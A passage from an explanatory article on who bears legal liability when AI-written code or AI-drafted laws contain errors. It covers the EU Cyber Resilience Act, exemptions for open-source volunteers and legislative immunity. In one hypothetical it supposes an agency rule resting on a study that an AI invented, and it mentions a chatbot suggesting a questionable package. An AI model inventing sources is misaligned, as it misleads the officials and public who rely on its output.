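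The Cyber Resilience Act targets the flaws themselves. A manufacturer must sell its product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, which would include checking a package that a model had recommended. A programmer who installed "club-stopwatch" because a chatbot suggested it would struggle to show due diligence. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This requirement also covers products already on the market.

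The act would probably not have covered Moltbook, the best-known case, though. It applies to hardware and software products and the remote services they need to work, and an ordinary website is not such a product. If the running club's organiser sold a phone app with the same open database behind it, the act would cover the app, and from December 2027 the missing access rule would be a breach. That breach could also support a claim under the liability law, because courts will presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

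Both laws protect volunteers. A programmer who writes free software in her spare time and publishes it is not liable for it, even if a company later builds it into a product, in which case the company is liable. She can lose the exemption if she charges for the software or supplies it in return for personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act also creates a category of "stewards", such as foundations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines.

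If an AI-written change to the Linux kernel contains a flaw, and a company ships that kernel in a baby monitor, the company is liable for the monitor. It can't shift that liability to the volunteer whose name is on the change. This gives companies a good reason to ask how the projects they depend on review AI contributions, and perhaps to help pay for the reviews.

### Who answers for a faulty law

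Nobody has a comparable claim against a legislator. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued over their legislative acts, and in 1998 the Supreme Court confirmed that local legislators have absolute immunity for theirs. Brazil's constitution gives city councillors immunity for their opinions, words and votes. If the water-meter ordinance cost Porto Alegre's utility a lot of money, the utility could ask the council to amend it or challenge it in court, but it could not recover the money from Rosário.

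Agencies are almost as safe from claims for money. A court can set aside an AI-drafted rule that rests on an invented study, but that does not compensate anyone. Suppose the department relaxed the inspection of tank-car brakes because of such a study and a train derailed. People living beside the track could sue the railway, but a claim against the department would probably fail, because the federal law that allows claims against the government excludes discretionary decisions. The EU is a partial exception. Its highest court has held that a member state may have to compensate people for legislation that seriously breaches EU law. The state pays, not the legislators, and a drafting error that breaches no EU law does not give rise to such a claim.

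This immunity exists for good reasons. Legislators who could be sued over every clause would hesitate to pass laws, and rich opponents would sue most often. Errors would also be hard to identify. A heater that stays on all night is plainly defective, but a tax credit that excludes poor families may be a mistake or may be what the majority wanted. The usual penalties for bad drafting are therefore political, and they work badly for a faulty definition that few voters will hear about.

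If a badly programmed ticket machine overcharges a 65-year-old woman for a bus fare, she can ask for her money back because the law entitles her to the lower fare. If the mistake is in the statute instead and a court reads it strictly, the higher fare was lawful, and she has to wait for an amendment.
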